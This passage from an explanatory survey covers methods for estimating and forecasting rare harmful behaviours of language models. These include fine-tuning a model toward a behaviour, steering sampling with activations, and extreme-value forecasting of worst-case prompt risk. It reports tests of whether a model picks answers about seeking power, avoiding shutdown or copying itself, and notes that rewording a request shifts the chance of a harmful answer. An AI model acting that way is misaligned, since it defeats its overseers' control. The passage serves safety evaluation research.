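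This requires some harmful examples to start from, and for very rare behaviour there may be none. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model's weights. They use a score that rises as a response gets closer to the behaviour, so training can make progress before the behaviour has ever occurred. A second term in the training objective keeps the altered model similar to the original.

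They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In one group, the events were appearances of certain words. For those with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training it needed. With 128 samples from GPT-2, the smaller of two models, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, whereas ordinary sampling would almost always have given zero.

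The main danger is that the altered model learns to produce only some versions of the event. Suppose a harmful action can happen in two equally likely ways, and the altered model makes only one of them common. Most estimates will then be about half the true probability. If one way is likelier and the model misses it, the error can be much larger, and the samples may contain no sign of the error. The tests also used small models and events that a program could check exactly. Measuring how often a current AI agent would delete a database is much harder.

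Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without altering the model. Their program generates many responses at once and stops at intervals, using the model's internal activations to identify which unfinished responses look most likely to lead to the rare event. It devotes more of its remaining samples to continuing those, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. As with the failure predictor for the humanoid, the gain depends on whether the signal identifies the cases that lead to the rare event.

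### Forecasting beyond the test set

These methods measure the risk of a given prompt, but a widely used model receives far more prompts than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of the worst prompt in a large set from a much smaller one. For each test prompt, they first measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the value of $p$ that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$,

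$$-\ln Q(n)\approx k\,n^{-b},$$

where the constants $k$ and $b$ come from fitting the ten riskiest test prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of about $10^{-8}$ of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of 10%. The behaviour would probably not appear in a test that drew one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

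In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts asked for instructions for making dangerous substances, and the risk was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts as the average, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk.

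The method was more accurate on some other tasks. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, its forecasts of the highest risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what the model would do in open-ended situations.

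The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%. Forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 test prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All these forecasts assume that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Angell and colleagues, who also forecast the risk of unseen prompts from measured ones, found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real prompts after release. This would make the forecasts less sensitive to such changes and could show how much longer a model can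 stay in use at low risk.
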